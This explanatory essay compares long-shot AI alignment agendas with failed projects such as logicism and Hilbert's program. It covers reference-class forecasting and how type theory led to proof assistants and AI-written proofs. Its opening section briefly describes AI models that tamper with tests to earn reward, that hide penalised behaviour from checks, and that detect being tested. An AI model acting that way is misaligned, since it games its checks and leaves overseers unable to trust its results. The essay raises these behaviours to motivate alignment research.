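# Failed mathematics and AI moonshots as reference classes for alignment agendas

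## Alignment long shots and the idea of a reference class

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing from the UK's House of Commons Library, describes the field as ways of reducing the risks from AI, including by keeping systems in line with human values. The alignment problem arises because developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They train a neural network on examples and then reward it for outputs they like, and what the network learns can differ from what they meant to teach. For example, a system rewarded for passing software tests may learn to write good software, or it may learn to tamper with the tests.

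Most alignment researchers work step by step. They find a way in which a current model misbehaves, try a fix and measure whether the misbehaviour becomes rarer. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved in this direction. The team once aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. It now picks measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal and judges its methods by how well they do on those tasks. Nanda's evidence included an Anthropic study of whether a Claude Sonnet model could detect that it was being tested. In that study, a simple adjustment to the model's internal signals worked better than more complex methods.

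A smaller number of researchers want a complete solution. They worry that step-by-step fixes are developed on systems that people can still check and correct. A more capable system might learn to keep a penalised behaviour while avoiding the penalty, and tests on weaker predecessors might not reveal this. Developers would then need a method that does not depend on catching every fault, and they might have only months or a few years to find one. These researchers therefore think it makes sense to start early, even if they are unlikely to succeed.

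Such an agenda is a *long shot*, also called a moonshot: a research agenda whose own backers think it will probably miss its main goal, and which they pursue because success would be worth a great deal. Three current examples are these:

- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on idealized agents, meant to supply the theory that alignment needs. Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes days of reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, with no experiments.
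- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is looking for an automatic way to produce mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of a neural network's behaviour derived from its internal computation and not only from sampled inputs and outputs.
- Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder; in a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) gave its aim as combining scientific world-models with mathematical proofs to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI.

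ARC fits the definition most exactly, since its leadership thinks full success unlikely. ARIA talks about ambition more than odds.

A project's *headline goal* is the main result it publicly promised, in its founders' original words. The original wording matters because goals change. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, from early 2024, was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. By May 2026 such a consensus looked less likely to come in time, and the programme had turned to tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software and models. A *byproduct* is a lasting, useful result other than the headline goal, such as a theorem, tool, method, institution or body of trained people.

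### The inside view and the outside view

A forecaster can estimate a long shot's chances by studying the agenda itself, including its plan, people and first results, or by looking at how earlier projects of the same kind turned out. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, calls information about the case at hand singular and information about the outcomes of similar cases distributional. For a new novel, singular information covers the author, style and plot, while distributional information covers the sales of other novels. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to help predict it. The *base rate* is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome, such as the share of novels that sold more than 15,000 copies.

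Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information, the details of the case at hand, even when it is thin and unreliable, and give too little weight to the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. In planning, this leads to the *planning fallacy*, in which people underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even when they have seen earlier projects overrun. Their first examples were scientists and writers. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but the error often persists even when low estimates are penalized, so they looked for a cause in how people reason. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, the workers do not strike, the weather holds, and many other conditions are met. If there are ten independent mishaps, each with a 7% chance, the chance that at least one will happen is 52%, and people are poor at judging this intuitively.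 Adding a safety margin rarely corrects the error, because planners start from the original figure and adjust it too little.

A forecaster takes the *inside view* by working through the particulars of a project, and the *outside view* by treating the project as one of many and asking how long such projects usually last. The outside view requires no theory of how this particular plan might fail.

Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes a forecast that one group made using both the inside and the outside view. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two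 and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about other teams that had started from nothing. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had all taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how this team compared with the others, Fox rated it slightly below average.

Fox's written estimate had agreed with everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own team's work. After he told his colleagues the figures, they discussed them for a few minutes and carried on as before. The team finished the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

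Eight years is within Fox's range, but Kahneman calls the accuracy a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the method. Fox was relying on his memory of an unspecified number of teams. Kahneman claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen reference class, shows roughly where the answer lies and may reveal that the inside view is far off.

A forecaster does not have to discard what is special about a case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure in five steps: choose a reference class, estimate the spread of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate for the case, judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, and then move the estimate toward the class average. In symbols,

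forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average),

where ρ is the correlation between estimates of this kind and actual outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes that, given two manuscripts, she could pick the better seller 80% of the time. That gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which Kahneman and Tversky accept as a crude stand-in for ρ, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If her impressions predicted nothing, ρ would be zero and every manuscript would get the same forecast of 4,000.

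Knowing the details of a particular case also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With ρ at 0.4, the range for the case is still 92% as wide.

Nobody has measured ρ for judgments about which research agendas will solve alignment, and there is little reason to expect it to be high, since feedback is rare and slow. A low value keeps the forecast close to the class average, so a forecaster who follows the procedure will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky raised this objection themselves. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional, which is not worth it in most situations. A funder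 of long shots might gladly accept many misses, because one success could outweigh them, but the value of a success is no reason to raise its estimated probability.

Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) argues that people who treat each decision as unique make forecasts that are too optimistic, and that they are also too cautious about risk because they overlook how risks even out over many separate bets. A research funder could make both mistakes at once, overrating the agenda under review while backing too few agendas overall.

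Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested the five-step procedure. Planners later adopted the general idea for large projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice to use reference class forecasting alongside traditional methods, along with a remark that it helps with non-routine projects. Even an unusual bridge or railway has predecessors with known budgets and final costs, but the choice of predecessors is open to dispute for a research agenda that would be the first of its kind to succeed.

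### The reference class problem

The *reference class problem* is that any single project belongs to many classes, which have different base rates. Philosophers have often treated it as a difficulty for accounts that define probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects versions of the other leading accounts.

Kahneman and Tversky described a mild form of the problem of choosing a reference class, using an example from publishing. An editor forecasting a new book's sales could compare it with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. The widest class gives the best statistics but mixes very different books. There may be few books by the same author, though they seem the natural comparison, and the new one could sell outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky thought books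 on the same topic might be the best compromise in this example.

The possible reference classes differ much more for alignment. ARC's project is mathematics, an AI project, an attempt to explain a puzzling phenomenon, and the research plan of a small organization. The same difficulty shaped an argument among readers of Alex_Altair's post, which had compared agent foundations with cosmology, nuclear physics and the theory of computation. Altair supposed that Alan Turing advanced the theory of computation in 1936 without needing experiments to get past any obstacle. An anonymous commenter objected that these are fields that succeeded, that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, and that computation may be unique in how neatly it can be formalized. The commenter also asked why physics should be the model, when the study of intelligence might have more in common with biology or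 sociology. Another commenter, aysja, replied with a list of concepts that began as philosophical or mathematical thinking, including relativity, information theory and Turing machines. Most experiments come to nothing too, aysja added, and a base rate of success leaves out how much the successes were worth.

The first commenter is right that a list of successes doesn't provide a success rate, and aysja is right that a low success rate doesn't rule out an approach. Neither of them counted cases, and a count would not have settled the argument because they disagreed about which cases to include.

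Kahneman and Tversky offered a partial remedy, which is to compare a different quantity. The costs of developing two unrelated technologies have little to do with each other, but the percentages by which the projects overran their budgets are easier to compare, because both reflect how realistically people plan. A historian can compare a program in logic from the 1900s with a computer project from the 1980s in the same way. Their results have no common unit, but the historian can measure each against its founders' promises and count the years until something it produced came into wide use.

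### Six failed projects

The historical cases come from mathematics and computing, the two fields that the three alignment agendas draw on most.

| Project | Dates | Headline goal |
|---|---|---|
| Logicism | 1884 to 1913 | Derive arithmetic, and later the rest of mathematics, from logic alone |
| Hilbert's program | About 1920 to 1931 | Put all of mathematics on explicit axioms and prove, by simple finite reasoning, that they never lead to a contradiction |
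| Early machine translation | 1954 to 1966 | Translate Russian scientific texts into English without human help |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982 to 1992 | Build parallel computers that reason over stored knowledge and converse in everyday language |
| Lisp and logic machines | About 1980 to the early 1990s | Run AI programs faster than ordinary computers can, on hardware designed for AI programming languages |
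| Cyc | From 1984 | Write down human common sense by hand, so that machines can reason with it and learn the rest by reading |

These six cases are included because they are well-known failures, so their failure rate can't be used to estimate how often long shots fail. They can still show in detail how ambitious projects go wrong and what remains afterwards. Not all of them were long shots in the strict sense. David Hilbert, for example, expected his program to succeed, and it looks like a long shot only in hindsight.

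Six questions apply to each case. What did the founders promise, and how did they plan to achieve it? Were they stopped by a proof that the goal was impossible, a cheaper rival, a loss of funding, or a task larger than anyone had thought? What byproducts did the project leave, and how many years passed before other people relied on them? What could an informed observer have known at the time? The last question needs the most care, because Kahneman and Tversky warned of a hindsight fallacy, in which people overestimate how predictable an outcome was. The answer therefore has to rest on evidence available before the project failed.

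## Logicism, and how its theory of types reached proof assistants

In 1884 the German mathematician Gottlob Frege argued that arithmetic is part of logic, a view now called *logicism*. Immanuel Kant had held that even 7 + 5 = 12 rests on an intuition of time as an endless series of moments. Frege disagreed, arguing that a truth of arithmetic needs no intuition if it can be traced back to only general logical laws and definitions. He applied logicism to the whole numbers and the real numbers but not to geometry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logicism and Neologicism* (2013). Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead aimed to cover nearly all of pure mathematics in the three volumes of *Principia Mathematica* (1910 to 1913).

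To show that arithmetic needs only logic, Frege had to make sure that no other assumption slipped in between the steps of a proof. So he built a *formal system*, a precise language with axioms and rules of inference, in which a reader can check a proof mechanically. His system, published in 1879, was the first adequate for the mathematical reasoning of its time.

Frege's account of number begins with counting. "There are exactly two apples in the basket" can be said without a number word, as "there is an apple in the basket, and another apple, and no more." Two collections have the same number if their members can be paired one to one, like cups with saucers. Zero is the number of things that are not identical to themselves. Frege got from each number to the next by counting the numbers so far. There are four numbers from 0 to 3, so 4 comes after 3. The series therefore never ends, however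 few physical objects exist.

Frege also wanted to say what a number is, and he answered that it is a class. The number two, for example, is the class of all two-membered classes. This required an axiom about classes, which he called Basic Law V and published in 1893:

{x : Φ(x)} = {x : Ψ(x)} if and only if, for every x, Φ(x) ⇔ Ψ(x).

The class of things meeting condition Φ is the same as the class of things meeting condition Ψ exactly when anything that meets either condition also meets the other.

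### Russell's paradox

In June 1902, while Frege's second volume was in press, Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

1. Take any condition Φ. Trivially, a thing meets Φ if and only if it meets Φ.
2. By Basic Law V, the class of things meeting Φ is identical to itself, so there is such a class. Every condition therefore has a class.
3. Take the condition "is not a member of itself". The class of horses meets it, because a class is not a horse. Let R be the class of everything that meets it.
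4. A thing belongs to R exactly when it is not a member of itself. So R is a member of R if and only if R is not a member of R.

In standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 2. A proof in Frege's system was therefore no longer evidence that its conclusion was true, although Frege had made no mistake in the individual steps.

In the 1893 foreword to his first volume, Frege wrote that he could see room for controversy only over Basic Law V, and that "this marks the place where the decision must fall." A few pages later he predicted that nobody would ever derive an obviously false result from his axioms. An informed reader could have known which axiom to attack nine years before Russell's letter, but few people read the book that closely. Frege himself feared that mathematicians would dismiss it as metaphysics and philosophers as mathematics.

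### Types, and what they cost

Russell blamed the paradox on circularity, since the definition of R generalizes over a range of things that includes R. In 1908 he published a remedy, the first *type theory*, which is a formal system that sorts expressions into types and forbids combining expressions whose types do not fit together.

In Russell's version, individuals have type 0, classes of individuals have type 1, classes of those classes have type 2, and so on. The formula "x is a member of y" is grammatical only if x has a lower type than y. Nothing has a lower type than itself, so "x is a member of x" and its negation are both ill-formed, and neither is true or false. The theory still allows ordinary classes, such as the class of horses, but the condition in step 3 can't be written, so the argument stops there.

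Frege's logic already had a similar hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Type Theory* notes that he distinguished objects from predicates, and predicates from predicates of predicates. Basic Law V undid this separation by giving every predicate a class and treating that class as an object.

The theory of types broke Frege's proof that there are infinitely many numbers. For Russell, a number was still a class of classes, so a collection of numbers has a higher type than its members, and the number of that collection has a higher type still. Counting the numbers so far no longer gives the next number of the same type. If the universe held only ten individuals, no class of individuals would have eleven or twelve members, so the numbers eleven and twelve would both be the empty class and would therefore be equal. To rule this out, Russell and Whitehead had to assume that there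 are infinitely many individuals. This assumption, the *axiom of infinity*, looks like a claim about how much the world contains.

Russell also ranked properties of the same type into *orders*, according to what their definitions generalize over, so that no definition could refer to a totality containing the thing defined. Ordinary mathematics constantly uses definitions that do. For instance, every set of real numbers with an upper limit has a least upper bound, but under Russell's rules that bound could have a higher order than the numbers it bounds, and the theorem no longer followed. To repair this, Russell added a second assumption, the *axiom of reducibility*, which states that every property, however complicated its definition, applies to exactly the same things as some property of the simplest order.

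Critics said that neither axiom was logic. They also observed that reducibility let back in the definitions the orders were meant to exclude, so dropping the orders would be simpler. In the 1920s Leon Chwistek and Frank Ramsey did so, and found that types alone were enough to block Russell's paradox. By then mathematicians were turning to the set theory of Ernst Zermelo and Abraham Fraenkel, which was closer to how they already worked and was not presented as pure logic. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 added to logicism's decline.

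### The neo-logicists' reply

Linsky and Zalta (2014), in *What is Neologicism?*, report wide agreement that logicism is false and that the early program did not succeed. Some philosophers think this verdict gives up too much. Their case rests on *Hume's principle*, which Frege had considered in 1884:

the number of Fs = the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs pair off one to one.

Frege rejected Hume's principle as a definition of number because it determines when two numbers are the same but not what numbers are, or even whether Julius Caesar is one. He turned to classes to fill that gap, and his theory of classes relied on Basic Law V. In 1965 Charles Parsons noticed that Frege's informal derivation of arithmetic needed classes only to introduce numbers and to prove Hume's principle. If the principle is taken as an axiom, the rest of the derivation works without classes. Crispin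 Wright developed the idea in 1983, and in 1987 George Boolos described a model in which the principle holds without contradiction. The model contains the whole numbers and one extra object, which serves as the number of every infinite collection.

Most of Frege's derivation survived the paradox. Hale and Wright (2005), in *Logicism in the Twenty-first Century*, take up his belief that the basic laws of arithmetic are *analytic*, meaning they follow from logic and definitions. Neo-logicists hold that Hume's principle gives the meaning of "the number of", and that a person who grasps the principle can work out arithmetic without intuition or experience.

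Boolos doubted that Hume's principle is logical or analytic, because it implies that infinitely many objects exist. Wright and Hale have to reply that a truth of logic can imply that things exist, which many philosophers deny. Paolo Mancosu raised another difficulty in 2016, which is that infinitely many rival principles agree with Hume's on finite collections but differ from it on infinite ones. All of them yield ordinary arithmetic, and it is hard to see why only one should be true by definition.

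Both objections leave the derivation intact. Ordinary arithmetic does follow from a single plausible principle and a strong logic, which is a good part of what Frege wanted, but philosophers still disagree about whether the principle is logic. Russell and Whitehead's broader claim, that all of mathematics reduces to logic, is harder to defend because it needed an axiom of infinity that they could not derive. Both versions of logicism missed their main goal, though Frege's came closer than the word "failure" suggests.

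### Proofs as programs

Types survived outside the philosophy of mathematics. In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church rebuilt the simple theory of types on the *lambda calculus*, his notation for defining and applying functions. Here too, types helped avoid a paradox, one found in the untyped version of his system, according to the Wikipedia article *Type theory*. In Church's theory every function has a type that specifies what it accepts and returns. A function of type A → B takes something of type A and returns something of type B.

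The arrow can also be read as "implies". A statement is then a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. Avigad (2017), in *Proof Theory*, explains this in terms of constructive mathematics, where a proof has to supply a construction that justifies the claim. A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A paired with a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

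The smallest example is the statement that A implies A. A textbook proof would read "assume A; then A." In Lean, a widely used system for writing such proofs, it is one line:

`theorem self (A : Prop) : A → A := fun a => a`

The part before `:=` states the claim. The part after it is a function that takes a proof of A, called `a`, and returns it unchanged. To check the proof, the computer confirms that the input and output both have type A, as the claim requires. It would reject the same function as a proof that A implies B, because the function returns something of type A where that claim requires type B. Compilers for typed programming languages check ordinary code in the same way.

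Lean is a *proof assistant*, software in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small trusted program checks. Proof assistants grew out of several lines of work, only some of which go back to Russell.

| Date | Work | Link to Russell's types |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | Simple types (Chwistek, Ramsey) | Direct: the types of *Principia* without the orders |
| 1940 | Church's simple type theory | Direct: the same hierarchy, built on functions |
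| 1967 | Automath (Nicolaas de Bruijn) | Mostly separate: de Bruijn worked out proofs as programs for himself |
| From 1971 | Per Martin-Löf's type theory | Mixed: constructive mathematics, with a hierarchy that repeats Russell's remedy |
| 1972 | LCF (Robin Milner) | Indirect, through typed functions; the small trusted core came from programming |
| From 1984 | Coq, called Rocq since 2025 (Thierry Coquand, Gérard Huet) | Through Martin-Löf and Automath |
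| 2013 | Lean (Leonardo de Moura) | Through Coq, whose logic it adapts |

*Principia* most clearly influenced proof assistants through Church, whose 1940 theory of types the HOL family uses as its logic. The reading of proofs as programs has another source and owes much to the constructive school of L. E. J. Brouwer and Arend Heyting, who rejected logicism. Haskell Curry noticed parts of it from the 1930s, and William Howard and de Bruijn arrived at it independently in the late 1960s.

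Martin-Löf's case falls in between. His first system, in 1971, had a type of all types, including itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed that this led to a contradiction, and Martin-Löf replaced the single type with an infinite hierarchy of types, each belonging to the next. Russell had used the same solution for the same kind of mistake some seventy years earlier. Rocq and Lean have such a hierarchy too.

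Machine-checked proof would probably have arrived without types, since Mizar, a proof assistant begun in Poland in 1973, is based on set theory. But every proof assistant depends on formal proof without gaps, which Frege introduced in 1879. The logicists' most widely used byproduct may therefore be this method, which they invented to reach their goal, rather than the theory of types, which came later as a response to the paradox.

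Practical results took much longer. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates two landmarks to 2005, both in what is now Rocq. Georges Gonthier checked the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map) in about 60,000 lines, and the CompCert project showed that people could prove a realistic C compiler correct. Both came 97 years after Russell's paper on types and needed computers, which none of the logicists had planned for.

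### AI-written proofs

Until recently the main obstacle was labour. A person had to spell out every step, and verifying a substantial program could take experts years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would change this, because their fabrications do little harm when a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker is small, and it is the only part that has to be trustworthy.

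His December 2025 forecast came true within a year. In September 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and that Claude produced it in 11 days with little human help. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a multi-year effort to formalize a proof of the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulated the company and noted that Claude had followed an exposition from 1995, while he was formalizing a more modern proof. The theorem was the last to be formalized from a well-known list of 100 challenges for proof assistants.

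Software followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, on 123 open-source libraries. Developers already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, but this can only sample the possible inputs. The team instead turned each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, and Claude tried to prove it for all inputs up to a set size.

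EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq's core checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 3,000 times the length of Gonthier's. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

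The guarantee covers 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. It also assumes a simplified model of the processor and operating system in which the program runs as a single thread. A library can meet all the guarantee's conditions and still return wrong answers.

Google DeepMind aimed at a stronger property in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the unmodified machine code of the library behind the Signal messaging app. They include a proof of forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if an attacker later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define "secure" and describe how the processor behaves.

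Errors in those trusted lines are now the main worry. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and the right statement to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but their reasoning is sound, and it also applies to Frege. He could check every step from his axioms to his theorems, but this did not reveal that one of the axioms was false.

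## Hilbert's program and what survived Gödel

In the early 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed guarding against faulty axioms like Frege's by proving mathematically that a given set of axioms can never lead to a contradiction. He had asked for such a proof for the real numbers in 1900, as the second of his 23 problems, and for some years he believed that *Principia Mathematica* had essentially solved the problem. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, reports that Hilbert dropped this view around 1920, mainly because he could not accept the axiom of reducibility as logic.

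Meanwhile L. E. J. Brouwer was attacking all reasoning that treats infinite collections as finished wholes, and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl had joined him. Hilbert replied in three talks in Hamburg in the summer of 1921. His program had two parts:

1. Write all of classical mathematics as a formal system.
2. Prove by *finitary* means that the system is consistent, so that no derivation in it ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

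This would, in Hilbert's words, "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all."

### Finitary reasoning and the infinite

Finitary reasoning deals only with finite objects that a person can survey completely. Hilbert's basic examples were rows of strokes. A person can confirm that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 by writing || followed by |||, then ||| followed by ||, and comparing the two rows. For a given number p, "there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1" is also finitary, since it abbreviates a finite list of alternatives. The classical principle that either every number has a certain property or some number lacks it is not finitary, because nobody can check every number.

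A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, even if it is about infinite sets. The consistency of a system is therefore a claim about finite objects, namely that no string of symbols is a correct derivation of 0 = 1 in that system. Hilbert hoped to prove this without using the methods he was trying to defend.

Weyl objected that Hilbert's program would establish consistency but not truth. Hilbert answered in a 1927 lecture with the example of Fermat's claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose a system with infinite sets proves this claim, but the claim is false. Then some four numbers form a counterexample, which can be checked by calculation. The system can reproduce that calculation, so it proves both the claim and an exception to it. A consistent system cannot do this, so if the system is consistent, the claim must be true. Rathjen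 and Sieg explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Proof Theory* (2024) that a finitary consistency proof would have turned any infinitary proof of such a claim into a finitary one. Mathematicians could then safely use infinite sets as intermediate steps in such proofs, as they use imaginary numbers in algebra.

Hilbert and his assistant Paul Bernays also had a method for showing that infinite reasoning cannot prove 0 = 1. A derivation that uses such reasoning contains terms like "a number with property A, if there is one." They replaced the term with 0 and calculated. If a step came out false, the calculation had produced a number that does have the property, so they used that number instead. A derivation of 0 = 1 would then become one that starts from true equations about particular numbers and uses a rule that never leads from truth to falsehood, which is impossible. The method is simple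 for one such term but becomes extremely complex when the terms are nested.

The work seemed to go well. Wilhelm Ackermann's first proof for a system of analysis, the theory of the real numbers, contained an error. John von Neumann published a corrected proof in 1925, but only for a system without the induction axiom. Ackermann then revised his method, and in 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the consistency of number theory had been proved and that the proof for analysis lacked only an elementary lemma.

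### Gödel's two theorems

In early 1930 Kurt Gödel was himself trying to prove analysis consistent. That September he announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg. The theorem applies to any consistent formal system that contains some elementary arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, provided a mechanical procedure can recognize the system's axioms and check its proofs. In every such system there is a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* outlines the proof in five main steps.

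1. Give every formula and every proof a code number. "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is then a relation between numbers. A mechanical procedure can check it, and F can confirm or refute each particular case.
2. Let B(z) be the formula "no number is the code of a proof of the formula obtained by putting the number z into the formula with code z."
3. B has a code number too, b. Let G be the sentence B(b). It concerns the formula obtained by putting b into the formula with code b, and that formula is G. So F proves that G holds if and only if no number is the code of a proof of G.
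4. Suppose F proves G. Then some number is the code of that proof, and F can confirm it. By step 3, F also proves that G is false, so F is inconsistent.
5. Suppose F refutes G. Then F proves that some number is the code of a proof of G. If F is consistent, there is no such number, and F can confirm this for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on. F would then prove that such a number exists while ruling out every candidate.

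Consistency alone does not rule out the situation in step 5, so Gödel assumed slightly more. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

If F is consistent, G is true, because F contains no proof of it. Other systems can prove G, if only by adding it as an axiom, but each has its own unprovable sentence. The arithmetic condition is necessary, because the theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete, and Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that elementary Euclidean geometry is too.

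The second theorem follows from step 4, which showed that if F is consistent, F does not prove G. That argument uses only elementary reasoning about code numbers, so if F includes slightly more arithmetic, it can carry out the argument itself and prove "if F is consistent, then G." If F could also prove "F is consistent", it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, provided that the formula for "F is consistent" expresses provability in a standard way.

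### Which part each theorem refuted

Mathematicians completed the first part of Hilbert's program in one sense, since the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory are enough to derive all ordinary mathematics. But Hilbert also believed that mathematicians can find an answer to every mathematical question, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no single formal system will settle them all.

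The second theorem refutes the consistency part. If *Principia*, or even ordinary arithmetic, can reproduce all finitary reasoning, then it could reproduce any finitary proof of its own consistency. The theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

Craig Smoryński argued in 1977 that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is enough to defeat Hilbert's program. Each case of the Gödel sentence G for a system of finitary mathematics can be checked by calculation, so G is the kind of statement Hilbert wanted infinitary methods to prove safely. Infinitary mathematics proves G and finitary mathematics does not, so infinitary methods do more than shorten finitary proofs. Michael Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only a guarantee that infinitary mathematics never contradicts finitary mathematics.

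The one weak point in the argument from the second theorem is the word "finitary", which Hilbert illustrated with examples but never defined. In January 1931 Bernays wrote to Gödel that he did not consider it settled that formal systems can reproduce every finitary argument, and Gödel's paper also left open the possibility that they cannot. That year Hilbert proposed a new rule that accepts "for all x, A(x)" once finitary reasoning has established A(n) for every particular n. An ordinary formal system cannot contain a rule with infinitely many premises, so Gödel's theorem would not directly apply to a system with this rule.

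Since about 1934, few logicians have denied that Gödel's second theorem rules out the finitary consistency proof Hilbert wanted. Later definitions of finitism differ. William Tait identifies it with *primitive recursive arithmetic* (PRA), in which functions are defined by simple step-by-step recursion and induction applies only to statements that contain no "for all" or "there is". Charles Parsons allows less, excluding even exponentiation. Georg Kreisel allows as much as first-order arithmetic, usually called *Peano arithmetic* (PA), can prove. On all three definitions, PA can reproduce every finitary proof, so the second theorem applies.

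Some philosophers still try to save Hilbert's program. Detlefsen points to non-standard formulas for consistency that a system can prove about itself, though Zach thinks Hilbert would probably have rejected them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* also cites recent work by Paulo Guilherme Santos, Wilfried Sieg and Reinhard Kahle, who build on Sergei Artemov and argue that a "partial finitism" permits consistency proofs compatible with Gödel's theorem. Artemov treats consistency as a scheme with a separate statement for each derivation, instead of one general sentence. These proposals may rescue a version of the program, but they change what counts as a consistency proof.

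Less than ten years passed between the Hamburg talks and Gödel's paper. Few research programs fail as clearly as Hilbert's did, and it could fail that way only because he had stated exactly what he wanted to prove. Yet before September 1930 an outsider would have had good reason to expect success, since the leading experts said that the consistency of arithmetic had been proved. In April 1931 Bernays wrote to Gödel that he had repeatedly gone through Ackermann's revised proof, considered it correct, and could not see where it used methods beyond arithmetic. Von Neumann soon found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure. The experts had missed the flaw for years, and they found it only after Gödel's theorem implied that there had to be one.

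According to *In the Shadow of Incompleteness*, von Neumann and Jacques Herbrand thought that Gödel had undermined the program, while Gödel and Bernays saw room for a fruitful theory of proofs. Bernays later wrote the two volumes of *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1934 and 1939), which appeared under Hilbert's name and his own. The second volume contains the first detailed proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

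### Gentzen's consistency proof

Gerhard Gentzen, a young logician in Göttingen, asked how far beyond finitary reasoning a consistency proof for PA would have to go. His published proof of 1936 used *ordinals*, which are positions in an order that continues past the whole numbers. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first position beyond all such towers is ε₀ (epsilon-zero). Any descent through the ordinals ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω lands on some whole number, perhaps a million, and at most a million steps remain.

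Gentzen assigned each derivation in PA an ordinal below ε₀, written as a finite string of symbols. He then described a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists below ε₀, so PA is consistent.

Everything in this proof is finitary except the claim that no descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ goes on forever. PA can't prove that claim, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Gentzen later showed that PA does prove induction up to each ordinal below ε₀. So ε₀ measures exactly how far the proof goes beyond PA, and logicians now measure the strength of other systems the same way.

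It is less clear that Gentzen's proof gives anyone a reason to trust arithmetic. He called his principle indisputable, and he may have been right, but someone who doubts PA could doubt it too. For stronger systems, the ordinals become so complicated that the results mean less and less to non-specialists, as Solomon Feferman complained in 1988.

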